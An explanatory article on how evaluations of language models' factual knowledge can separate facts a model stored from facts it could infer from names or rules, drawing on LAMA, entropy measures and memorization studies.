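# Telling derivable facts from arbitrary ones when testing what language models know

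## What a factual question asks of a language model

A language model can answer a factual question correctly in two ways. It may have stored the fact itself, or it may infer the answer from something else, such as a name, a rule or another fact. A stranger's birthday is an *arbitrary fact* because no pattern determines it, so a model can know it only if its training text contained it. A stranger's native language is more often a *derivable fact*, because the person's name or country of birth tends to indicate it. Tests of what models know usually count both kinds of right answer together.

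Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) use a quiz to explain the problem in *E-BERT*. Someone who claims to know a great many facts is asked for the native language of the actor Jean Marais and correctly says French. Asked the same question about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname, they wrongly say Italian. Half marks is a decent score, but Jean is a typical French name, so they may have guessed the first answer from the name too. They could also have known about Marais and guessed only for Ceccaldi, and the correct answer alone doesn't show which.

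The quiz-taker stands in for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For five French-speaking actors, BERT answered French for Marais, Italian for Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. Poerner and colleagues picked these five as illustrations, so one right answer out of five is weak evidence of how BERT does in general. In most of its errors, BERT chose a language that the name sounds like, which makes the errors more informative than the score.

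### Training text and parameters

Developers build a language model by running a very large amount of text, the training text, through a program that predicts missing words. Usually the missing word is the next one, but for BERT it can be anywhere in the sentence. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the program's parameters to make the right words slightly more probable. Parameters are the numbers that determine how a model processes inputs to generate outputs (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The larger version of BERT has 340 million parameters and was trained on 3.3 billion words of English Wikipedia and books. Newer models are far bigger. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has about 600 billion parameters.

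After training, the model keeps its parameters but not the text. The same parameters encode grammar, spelling, the association between "Jean" and France, and whatever individual facts the model retained, with no separate entry for Jean Marais. *Recall* means producing an answer from the specific fact stored in the parameters. The output alone doesn't distinguish recall from a good inference based on the name, because both give the answer "French".

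### LAMA and the knowledge-base idea

Testing a model on thousands of facts is easier if all the facts have the same form. Knowledge bases such as Wikidata are databases that record each fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, for example (Jean Marais, native language, French). Researchers usually call the answer the object.

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned such triples into a fill-in-the-blank test called LAMA, short for LAnguage Model Analysis. For most of the test, they wrote one sentence template per relation by hand, for instance "[S] was born in [O]". They filled in the subject, blanked out the answer, and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. The model scored a point if the right word came first. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill the blank in a sentence expressing it.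 The models had no extra training on such questions, and every answer had to be a single word from the list, so the answer to a date-of-birth question in LAMA is only a year.

The scores varied widely with what the question was about. The third column of the table gives the score of a baseline that ranks answers by how common they are for that relation in the test. No one could score higher than this by giving the same answer every time.

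| Part of LAMA | Facts | Commonest answer (%) | BERT-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 1,825 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Place of birth | 2,937 | 4.6 | 16.1 |
| Place of death | 765 | 6.8 | 14.0 |
| 41 relations from Wikidata | 34,039 | 22.0 | 32.3 |
| Common-sense relations | 11,458 | 4.8 | 19.2 |

The comparison with older technology impressed people. Petroni and colleagues also ran a system that extracts facts from sentences and files them in a knowledge base. They gave it sentences known to state the tested facts and generous help with matching names. It scored 33.8% on the Wikidata relations, barely ahead of BERT-large, and scored below BERT-large on the birth and death questions. They concluded that language models trained on ever more text "might become a viable alternative to traditional knowledge bases".

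These numbers are weak evidence for that conclusion. BERT-large did worse on dates of birth than a fixed answer would have, so its score is no evidence that it had stored any dates. On the Wikidata relations, always giving the most common answer would get about two thirds of BERT-large's score. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT-large may not have got its good results "for the right reasons", since it could have learned which words tend to occur together. One of their measurements suggests that it did. BERT-large did better when the answer was a word that occurred often in its training text, but not when the subject occurred often. If it were mostly recalling facts about the subject, one would expect it to do better on frequent subjects too.

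Later projects pursued the knowledge-base idea at a much larger scale. For *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about the things in its answers, and so on for ten layers. This produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million subjects, for about $14,000 in fees. In an automated check of 1,000 random triples, 75.5% were true, 19.5% were false, and the rest were plausible but unconfirmed. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), a tool that lets anyone do the same with any model, warns that the extracted triples are a lower bound on what the model holds, since rewording a question can bring out more. It also warns that the triples include false beliefs on purpose, because the tool is for inspecting a model and does not guarantee truth. Neither project labels its triples by how the model arrived at them. A triple giving Swedish citizenship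 to someone with a Swedish name may be a stored fact, or GPT-4.1 may have inferred it from the name when asked.

### Questions without books, and answers without knowledge

LAMA's questions are *closed-book questions*, which the model must answer without documents, search or other tools. The name comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compares a system that searches a text collection to a student in an open-book exam. Roberts and his colleagues trained their own model, T5, further on question-and-answer pairs and then gave it questions alone. Its score on TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz websites, rose from 29.1% to 50.1% as the model grew from 220 million to 11 billion parameters.

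Roberts and colleagues reasoned that a question with no supporting text shows how much knowledge a model has stored in its parameters, just as a student in a closed-book exam must have memorized the material. But students in closed-book exams also work out answers and guess from the wording of the question. Similarly, withholding the text stops a model from looking up the answer, but it can still infer the answer from the name "Jean".

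Two experiments help to interpret closed-book scores. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares closed-book answers with answers given alongside a passage from the model's own training text that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply for every model when the passage was supplied, though the relative gain shrank as the models grew. So a model can fail to recall a fact from its training text even when it can use that fact with the passage in front of it. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models on anonymised text and tested them on LAMA. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 3.8%, against 40.3% for a matching model trained on ordinary text. The paper attributes the drop to suppressed recall of facts, which probably explains most of it. Yet anonymising a text removes both the link between Jean Marais and French and the link between people called Jean and French, and the LAMA score doesn't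 show which loss caused the drop.

A closed-book question can end in a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement that the model presents as true, such as the answer "Italian" for Ceccaldi. *Abstention* means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

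A plain accuracy score treats those three dates exactly like three abstentions. The cost of that is visible in figures that OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |

By accuracy o4-mini is slightly the better model. It is also wrong on three questions out of four, and almost never abstains.

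### What one accuracy figure leaves out

Counting abstentions separately fixes part of this, but not the problem with the right answers in the quiz. An accuracy figure combines answers that the model recalled with answers that it inferred, so changing the proportion of the two in the test changes the figure even when the model stays the same.

Poerner and colleagues found that the smaller version of BERT correctly answered 72.2% of LAMA's native-language questions and 1.6% of its birth-date questions. It would score 37% on a test with equal numbers of each, 65% with nine language questions for every birth date, and about 9% with that ratio reversed. None of these three scores would predict how it will do on the next birth date or the next native language. Even the 72.2% is an unreliable forecast, because it depends on how many people in the test have names that match their language. When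 Poerner and colleagues filtered out the questions with overly helpful names, BERT's score on native languages dropped sharply.

Models newer than BERT present the same difficulty. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". It may have stored the author's birthplace, or it may have guessed the country from her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, completes correctly and that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. They judged that the model had probably relied on a shortcut of this sort for 510 of them, about 42%. The model may still have stored some of these facts, since a fact can be both stored and easy to guess, but that is a large share of doubtful cases for a collection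 meant to show recall.

Language models can recall arbitrary facts as well as infer derivable ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models rarely hallucinate about the capitals of countries, which training text mentions repeatedly. Models can name Canberra as Australia's capital, for example, even though nobody could work that out from first principles. A model can answer a question about an arbitrary fact only if the fact was in its training text and the model retained it in a form that the question can bring out, but it may be able to infer a derivable fact without meeting either condition.

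For example, a small café in Lyon has its prices in euros, which anyone can work out from the fact that Lyon is in France, but its telephone number is arbitrary beyond the first few digits. If the training text never mentioned the café, a model will still almost certainly give the right currency. It may give a telephone number just as confidently, with the correct dialling code but the wrong remaining digits.

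## What makes a fact arbitrary or derivable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) draws a general distinction that separates the Lyon café's currency from its telephone number, and then builds a theorem on it. Kalai and Vempala call a fact systematic if rules settle whether it is true, such as the inequality 572 < 120523. A model can get this inequality right without having seen it, because its training text contains enough other numbers for it to learn how to compare them. When a model gets a systematic fact wrong, people often call it an arithmetic or reasoning error rather than a hallucination.

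Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because of its good reviews. The wording is fairly predictable, since "sandwich" is a likely word after "tuna", but the fact itself is not, and most sentences of this form would be false if a model made them up. Someone who has never come across this lunch can't work out whether it happened.

In the simplest version of Kalai and Vempala's theory, every arbitrary statement that the training text left out is equally likely to be true. This assumption fails for people with fixed habits. If Wilkins ate the same lunch in the same place every day, a model could learn the habit and correctly predict next Tuesday's lunch. Kalai and Vempala therefore don't count facts about such "predictable eaters" as arbitrary, and they admit that the assumption may fail for facts with "a mild systematic component".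 Facts can also overlap. If Wilkins ate lunch at Salumeria on Tuesday, then Wilkins has eaten there at some point, so a model that stores the first fact doesn't need to store the second.

Kalai and colleagues gave a stricter definition of an arbitrary fact in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The right answer to each question is drawn at random from a set of equally likely answers, independently of the answers to other questions. Equal likelihood means that the question contains no clue to its own answer, and independence means that other facts don't help either. Birthdays come close to meeting both conditions. Twins are an exception to independence, because anyone who knows one twin's birthday almost always knows the other's.

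Many facts are neither fully derivable nor fully arbitrary. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to science, where a model would have almost no chance of proposing a new material that works if all unseen statements were equally likely to be true. The paper therefore adds a middle group of candidates, which the training data makes more plausible without settling whether they are true. Native languages often belong in a similar group, since a surname such as Ceccaldi is a real clue but can mislead. It is therefore more useful to treat the distinction as a matter of degree and ask how uncertain someone with general knowledge would still be about the answer after reading the question.

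### Measuring the uncertainty in bits

*Entropy*, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely answers, and each doubling of the number of answers adds another bit. Eight equally likely answers therefore have an entropy of 3 bits, and N equally likely answers have an entropy of log₂ N. The general formula also covers answers that are not equally likely:

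H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability of a possible answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Entropy is highest when all the answers are equally likely and zero only when one is certain (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*). It is close to the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find the answer.

The probabilities have to be those of someone who has general knowledge and sees the question but has not learned the fact itself. Otherwise every famous fact would have zero entropy and count as derivable.

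| Question | What remains open | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's birthday | 365 equally likely dates | log₂ 365 | 8.5 |
| An institution's founding year | 500 equally likely years | log₂ 500 | 9.0 |
| Native language of someone with a telling name | One language at 90%, one alternative at 10% | 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) | 0.5 |
| Last digit of an ISBN, given the other twelve | One possible digit | log₂ 1 | 0 |

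The birthday figure assumes that births are spread evenly over the year, which isn't quite true, but this makes little difference. If births were 20% more common on half of the dates than on the other half, the entropy would fall by less than 0.01 bits. Knowing that a birthday is in autumn lowers the entropy much more, to 6.5 bits, because only about 91 dates are left.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives an institution's founding year as an example and, assuming a range of 1500 to 2025, estimates that it contains about 9 bits of information. The range depends on the institution. A railway museum can hardly be older than the railways, which leaves about 200 years, or 7.6 bits. General knowledge therefore removes a little over one bit, and a model still has to store the rest.

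The entropy of a person's native language, given their name, depends on how probability is spread over the less likely languages. If the remaining 10% were split evenly among ten languages instead of assigned to one, the entropy would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 bits, still far below the entropy of a birthday.

A question can have low entropy even if it doesn't contain a good clue. About one person in ten is left-handed, so whether a stranger is left-handed also has an entropy of about 0.5 bits, but knowing the stranger's name doesn't help to predict it. A coin toss has an entropy of only 1 bit because it has two outcomes, and no pattern helps to predict it. A clue's contribution is the difference between the uncertainty without it and the uncertainty with it. Suppose that, without the name, a person's native language could be any of 16 equally likely languages. The name then reduces the uncertainty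 from 4 bits to 0.5, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about left-handedness.

### Working out an ISBN check digit

An ISBN is a number that identifies a particular edition of a book. According to the International ISBN Agency's *ISBN Users' Manual* (2017), a modern ISBN has 13 digits in five parts: a three-digit prefix, a number for the country, region or language group, a number for the publisher, a number for the publication, and a check digit. A fixed algorithm computes the check digit from the other 12, so a computer can detect most typing errors.

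The manual's own ISBN is 978-92-95055-12-4. To work out the last digit, one multiplies the first twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3:

| Digit | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Product | 9 | 21 | 8 | 27 | 2 | 27 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 1 | 6 |

The products add up to 126. The next multiple of 10 is 130, and the difference between the two is 4, which is the check digit. (If the sum is already a multiple of 10, the check digit is 0.)

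If a book's 13-digit ISBN ends in 4, someone who has the first twelve digits and knows the check-digit rule can calculate the 4 with certainty. Someone who has only the book's title faces ten possible digits, or about 3.3 bits of uncertainty. The digit is the same in both cases, so whether it is derivable depends on what the question supplies.

The rest of the number shows how to treat an identifier with a meaningful beginning and an arbitrary remainder. Its total uncertainty is the sum of the uncertainty in each part, given the parts before it. Someone who has seen other books from the same publisher may already know the first ten digits, 978-92-95055. The two-digit publication number has 100 possible values, so it adds at most 6.6 bits, and the check digit adds nothing. Nearly all the uncertainty in this 13-digit number is therefore in two digits. For a large publisher, whose publication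 numbers can have six digits, it would be up to 20 bits. A model could produce the first ten digits of the manual's ISBN correctly without knowing anything about the manual, so scoring it by the proportion of correct digits would greatly overstate what it knows about the manual.

### Harder cases

The weekday of a known date is as derivable as a check digit. Kalai and Vempala's paper is dated 21 March 2024. That year began on a Monday, and 21 March came 80 days later, which is eleven weeks and three days, so it was a Thursday. But if the question is on which weekday a certain person was born, and the date isn't given, the model must first recall the date, which is an arbitrary fact. Until it does, all seven weekdays remain possible, which is 2.8 bits of uncertainty.

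Family relations work the same way. If Ann's mother is Beth and Beth's mother is Carol, then Carol is Ann's maternal grandmother, with no uncertainty left. Without those two facts, the grandmother could be any of a huge number of women, and if there were a million equally likely candidates, the uncertainty would be about 20 bits. A question that states both facts therefore tests inference, while one that states neither tests whether the model can recall two arbitrary facts and combine them, unless it has stored the grandmother's identity directly. If the model gets the second kind of question wrong, the answer alone doesn't show whether it lacked a fact or failed to combine them.

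An irregular past tense is hard to classify because the general pattern gives the wrong answer. A learner of English who has never met the past tense of "go" might be 95% confident in "goed" and give "went" a chance of one in ten thousand. The entropy of the learner's guesses is less than 1 bit, so the fact looks derivable, but the learner will almost certainly get it wrong.

Entropy is an average, so it can hide exceptions. For a single fact, the relevant measure is the surprisal of the right answer, log₂(1/p), where p is the probability assigned to that answer. For "went", it is 13.3 bits. Past tenses are mostly derivable, but a speaker has to memorize "went". Some irregular verbs are partly derivable. Someone who knows "sang" and "rang" might correctly guess "sprang", but the same pattern would give the wrong past tense for "bring".

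The French actors Poerner and colleagues used to illustrate the problem differ in the same way. If a reasoner gives a 90% chance that Jean Marais's native language is French, the surprisal of the right answer is 0.15 bits. If the same reasoner gives Daniel Ceccaldi a 90% chance of Italian and only 10% of French, the right answer, the surprisal is 3.3 bits. Both questions have an entropy of about 0.5 bits. An evaluator who labels all native languages as derivable will therefore mislabel facts about people like Ceccaldi, which are the ones a model most needs to have stored.

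A national capital is easy to mistake for a derivable fact because so many people know it. Li notes that capitals tend to be large cities, at least in Europe, so the largest city is a sensible guess. If a reasoner gives the largest city a 75% chance and divides the rest equally among five others, the uncertainty is 1.4 bits. The guess works for France but gives Sydney instead of Canberra for Australia. A fact can be easy to recall without being derivable, like Canberra, or obscure without being arbitrary, like the currency of an unknown café.

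### One model's arbitrary fact can be another's derivable fact

The main objection to this measure is that the probabilities depend on what the reasoner already knows. A reasoner who doesn't know that Jean is a common French name has several bits of uncertainty about Marais's native language, and one who has never learned the ISBN rule has 3.3 bits about the check digit. Kalai and Vempala's own definition is relative in this sense, because it depends on what a model can infer from its training data, which differs between models.

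Reasoners also differ in how much they can compute. Shannon's entropy assumes unlimited computation, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. In their example, an eavesdropper intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages. With unlimited computation, the eavesdropper could decrypt the messages and read the opponent's plans, so the messages are highly informative by Shannon's measure. But they are useless to an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer and no key.

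Limits on computation matter for much easier questions too. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word contains only one. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word letter by letter and counted correctly. The task is hard partly because these models receive text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than single letters. The answer has no entropy by Shannon's measure for either model, but only R1 could derive it.

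Facts at the far end have a short explanation that no realistic reasoner could find. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random number, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million. An observer with unlimited computation could try every seed, so its uncertainty about the output is only 128 bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that if the generator is secure, an observer with realistic limits on computation has nearly as many bits of uncertainty as there are bits in the output. Programmers often use such generators to create access keys and identifiers. A key made this way is the output of a rule, but it is still arbitrary for the purpose of testing a language model.

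Another measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints an object, so it doesn't depend on anybody's probabilities. A program can print a thousand ISBN check digits from the rest of each ISBN with one short rule, while a thousand unrelated birthdays need a program about as long as the list. Grünwald and Vitányi show that Kolmogorov complexity and entropy nearly agree on average. Entropy is better for single questions, however, because Kolmogorov complexity varies with the programming language by a constant amount, which can be far larger than the complexity of an answer as short as a single date. Kolmogorov complexity also sets no limit on how long the program may run, so the million pseudorandom bits count as simple.

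The objection is correct that a fact is derivable only relative to a particular reasoner, but the label is still useful because an evaluator can fix the background knowledge and computation allowed and apply the same standard to every question. Xu and colleagues formalize this. They choose a set of predictors, such as all neural networks of a certain design, and find the one whose answers have the lowest average surprisal. That average is the entropy relative to the set, and it equals Shannon's entropy if the set contains every possible predictor. Adding predictors to the set can lower the entropy but never raise it. So giving a reasoner more computation, without taking anything away, may make some arbitrary facts derivable for it but cannot make a derivable fact arbitrary.

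An evaluator can also estimate these quantities from data. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) trains two models, one given the input and one given an empty input. The difference between their average surprisals is the number of bits the input contributes. For native languages, the evaluator could train one model on pairs of names and languages and the other on the languages alone, then test both on people who were not in the training data. The first model's average surprisal estimates how much uncertainty remains when the name is known, and the difference from the second model's shows how much the names helped.

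Such an estimate tends to overstate the uncertainty, because a model that predicts badly might have missed a pattern that a better one would find. A model that predicts the answers well for new people shows that a pattern exists, as long as its earlier training data did not include them. Evidence that a fact is derivable is therefore usually firmer than evidence that it is arbitrary.

The choice of reasoner matters more for some facts than for others. No reasoner can work out a stranger's birthday from a name, however much computation it uses, and everyone who knows the ISBN rule and can add will get the same check digit. The choice matters more for letter counts, native languages and capitals. Labeling these facts arbitrary or derivable is meaningful only if the evaluator states whether the model may write out its reasoning and what it should already know about names and cities.

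## How to tell whether a model memorized an answer or inferred it

"Arbitrary" and "derivable" describe facts, not how a particular model arrived at a particular answer. Storing and inferring can each lead to either kind of fact:

| | The model stored the answer | The model inferred the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Arbitrary fact** | It gives a minor author's birthday, which it stored from a biography. | It has never met the birthday, picks a plausible date and happens to be right. |
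| **Derivable fact** | It gives 2¹⁰⁰ in full because it stored all 31 digits from a web page. | It gives the euro as the currency of a café in Lyon that its training text never mentioned. |

The top right combination is rare because inferring an arbitrary fact amounts to guessing, and a guessed birthday is right about once in 365 attempts. The bottom left combination is probably common. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word regardless of how it does so, so the model can store facts that it could have inferred. A model that could infer Jean Marais's native language from his name may also have read many times that he was French. A model can also use both routes, with the name making "French" likely and a stored fact making it almost certain.

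A right answer alone doesn't show whether the model memorized it or inferred it, as the quiz about French actors illustrated, and the problem isn't limited to names. *SoK*, a survey of research on memorization (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of a model whose training text says that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at university X. If the model correctly answers that A studies at X, it may have inferred this from those two facts, memorized a statement of it, or guessed.

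A right answer is weaker evidence of memorization when the fact is easy to guess. Imagine a violinist called Ingrid Halvorsen, whose birthday (14 March) and Norwegian nationality appear in one online biography. Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of having stored each fact and always answers correctly if it has. Otherwise, it guesses the birthday correctly one time in 365 and the nationality nine times in ten. The answer "14 March" then raises the probability that the model stored the birthday from 50% to 99.7%, while the answer "Norwegian" raises the probability that it stored the nationality only to 53%.

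### Knowing a fact and reproducing a sentence

Researchers use the word "memorization" for two different things, storing a fact and storing a piece of text. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, define knowledge as information that a model has stored independently of the form in which it appeared in training. Knowing that Paris is France's capital is knowledge, while remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is memorization. A model might complete the first line of Halvorsen's biography word for word and still fail to give her date of birth when asked. It might also know the date without being able to reproduce any sentence that contains it.

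To separate memorization from inference in their training experiments, Zucchet and colleagues withheld some wordings of each made-up person's details and tested the model on those. A model that had stored only the original sentences would have no advantage on the withheld wordings. They also calculated how well a model could do if it had learned how common each answer was overall but nothing about individuals. Such a model's average surprisal equals the entropy of the answers, which is 8.5 bits for birthdays, so a model with a lower average must have learned something about particular people.

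This baseline works because no fact in their data can be inferred from another. For real nationalities, it would be too easy to beat. A model whose training data never mentioned Halvorsen could use her name to guess her nationality more accurately than it could from the overall mix of nationalities, so the baseline has to include what can be inferred from the name.

The methods below mostly measure how well a model predicts a whole text. To apply them to a single fact, an evaluator has to measure only how well the model predicts the words that state it, such as "14 March", preferably in a sentence worded differently from the training text.

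### Training models with and without the text

The most direct way to find out whether a model needed a text is to train it again without that text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this into a measure. The counterfactual memorization of a text x is:

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

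Performance here means the share of tokens (the chunks a model reads and writes, often words or parts of words) that a model predicts correctly from the text before them. The averages matter because two training runs on the same data differ by chance, which can hide the effect of a single text.

Training new models for each text would cost far too much, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, of about 112 million parameters each, on random quarters of a collection of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so they could use the same 400 models to score every document. They did this for three collections, one each of news, web pages and Wikipedia articles.

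In the news collection, an old press notice in capital letters scored 0.65, which means models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models trained without it. A report about a school's suspension of a student scored 0.28. Two almost identical notices about stock options scored about 0.04, because models could learn the wording from the many other notices like them.

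For Halvorsen, the evaluator can measure performance by the probability a model gives the right answer. If models trained on her biography give "14 March" a probability of 50%, and models trained without it give that date a probability of 1 in 365, the birthday scores the difference, almost 0.5. If the corresponding probabilities for "Norwegian" are 95% and 90%, the nationality scores 0.05. The biography made little difference to the nationality because models trained without it would usually answer "Norwegian" anyway.

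A high score is good evidence of storage, but a low one is ambiguous. Suppose ten websites carry copies of Halvorsen's biography, and each copy has a one in four chance of being included in a model's training data. About 92% of the models trained without one particular copy will still have been trained on at least one of the other nine. The birthday's score would be close to zero, even though nearly all the models were trained on the date and may have stored it. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect in their news collection, where texts with more near-duplicates tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39). Very difficult texts can also score low, because even models trained on them don't learn them.

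For facts, it makes more sense to remove every text that states the fact. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) train one model on all the training text and a second only on the part that doesn't contain the fact. The fact counts as learned from the removed texts if the first model ranks the right answer above all the alternatives and the second doesn't. Halvorsen's birthday would probably pass this test, but her nationality would probably fail it, because the second model would still rank "Norwegian" first.

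The difficulty with removal is finding everything that needs to be removed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Christoph and colleagues in which models recalled facts even though the researchers' matching found no place in the training text where the subject and answer appeared together. Christoph and colleagues attribute this to some answers being common in general and to models using related facts.

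### Subtracting what a general model can explain

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoid retraining by comparing the model with a second one, the reference model, which represents general knowledge of the kind of data in question. They measure information by compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits someone needs to write the text down with the model's help. Their measure is:

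unintended memorization of x = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model)

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode x using only the reference model, and the second is the number needed using both models. The difference is the information about x that the trained model adds to the reference model's general knowledge. Morris and colleagues call the rest of the trained model's information about x "generalization" or "intended memorization."

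Nobody can calculate the shortest possible encoding exactly, so they estimate it by the text's surprisal, log₂(1/p). For the second term, they use whichever of the two models gives the text the higher probability. With the same figures as before for Halvorsen, the calculation looks like this:

| | Reference model | Trained model | Calculation | Unintended memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 1 in 365 | 50% | 8.5 − 1 | 7.5 bits |
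| Nationality | 90% | 95% | 0.15 − 0.07 | 0.08 bits |

The trained model adds almost a hundred times as much information about the birthday as about the nationality. Morris and colleagues' own example is 2¹⁰⁰. Its 31 digits would take about 103 bits to store if they were random, but take almost none if the reference model can do the calculation.

The result depends heavily on the reference model. In experiments on ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used one trained on a much larger collection that included the trained model's data. That is reasonable for measuring how much of a text is typical, but it can fail for facts. If the reference model has also stored Halvorsen's birthday and gives it a probability of 50%, the unintended memorization is zero. As with entropy, the comparison needs general knowledge without the fact itself, so the reference model's training data should cover Norwegian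 names but not mention Halvorsen.

The measure also combines storing a fact with storing the text that stated it. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in theory by dividing the information a model retains into rules, facts that the rules don't determine, and a record of which examples were in the training data. The link between the name Halvorsen and Norway is one of the rules, the date 14 March is one of the facts, and any trace of the particular biography is part of the record of examples. This division helps show what a measurement should separate, but it doesn't provide a way to classify a single answer from a real model.

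Morris and colleagues also used their measure to estimate *capacity*, the number of bits of information that a model's parameters can hold. They trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token contains 11 bits, so a string contains 704. Because the tokens are random, no pattern helps to predict them, and anything a model learns about a particular string must be memorization. As the researchers added strings, the total amount memorized rose until it reached a limit that depended on the model's size.

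The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 strings. Doubling the number of bits used to store each parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the additional precision wasn't used to store data.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a birthday's 8.5 bits would take up between two and three parameters. This is only a rough guide to how many birthdays a model can store. The models in this experiment had at most 20 million parameters and were trained repeatedly on only the same strings. A model trained on ordinary text also needs parameters for language and general patterns, and it has to link each birthday to the right person. However, training may not find the best way to use the parameters, so 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound on their capacity.

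When Morris and colleagues instead trained models on ordinary web text with duplicates carefully removed, the models memorized less and generalized more as the amount of text grew. With enough text, the models could complete passages from their training data almost exactly as often as passages they had never seen. The researchers concluded that all the successful completions at that point came from generalization. A model can therefore reproduce a training passage word for word without having memorized it. Models trained on data with many duplicates may behave differently.

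### Sorting the text that a model reproduces

A cheaper approach is to start with text that the model reproduces and look for signs of how it did so. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, used Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. They took passages for which a model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly, and sorted them into three groups:

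- Recitation covers passages with at least six duplicates in the training text, such as software licences and Bible verses.
- Reconstruction covers passages that repeat themselves or count upwards in a regular way, so that the beginning determines the rest.
- Recollection covers everything else, which means passages that are neither much repeated nor predictable by these two rules.

Recitation made up most of the reproduced text at every model size. The share from recollection grew from 4.5% in a model with 70 million parameters to 11.3% in one with 12 billion, while the share from reconstruction barely changed. This suggests that even small models can continue simple patterns, and that larger ones reproduce more text that is rare.

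The sorting is less useful for facts. If a model reproduced Halvorsen's biography, the passage would count as recitation when many websites had copied it and as recollection when only one had it. The birthday and the nationality would be in the same group either way, because the rules for reconstruction don't cover inferring nationality from a name.

The boundaries between groups are doubtful even for text. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained small classifiers to identify a passage's group from the attention weights of Pythia models alone. These weights control how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. If the groups reflected different mechanisms, the classifiers should have been able to tell them apart.

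Dentan and colleagues compared two schemes for grouping passages. The first used Prashanth and colleagues' three groups, plus a fourth for text that the model did not reproduce. Its worst group, recollection, scored only 64.7 out of 100. The second, simpler scheme has three groups: passages that the model guessed because the opening largely fixes the continuation, passages that it recalled, and passages that it did not reproduce. Every group in this scheme scored at least 89.0. Three groups are easier to tell apart than four, but the simpler scheme remained clearly ahead after Dentan and colleagues adjusted for this. They suspect that much apparent memorization of rare passages comes from near-copies or from patterns that the earlier rules missed.

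Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use probabilities to distinguish memorized text from text that is merely common. They split a training passage into an opening and an ending and measure how likely the model is to produce the ending after that opening. Then they measure the ending's average probability across 5,000 openings drawn at random from the training data. If the ending is much more likely after its own opening, they count the passage as memorized.

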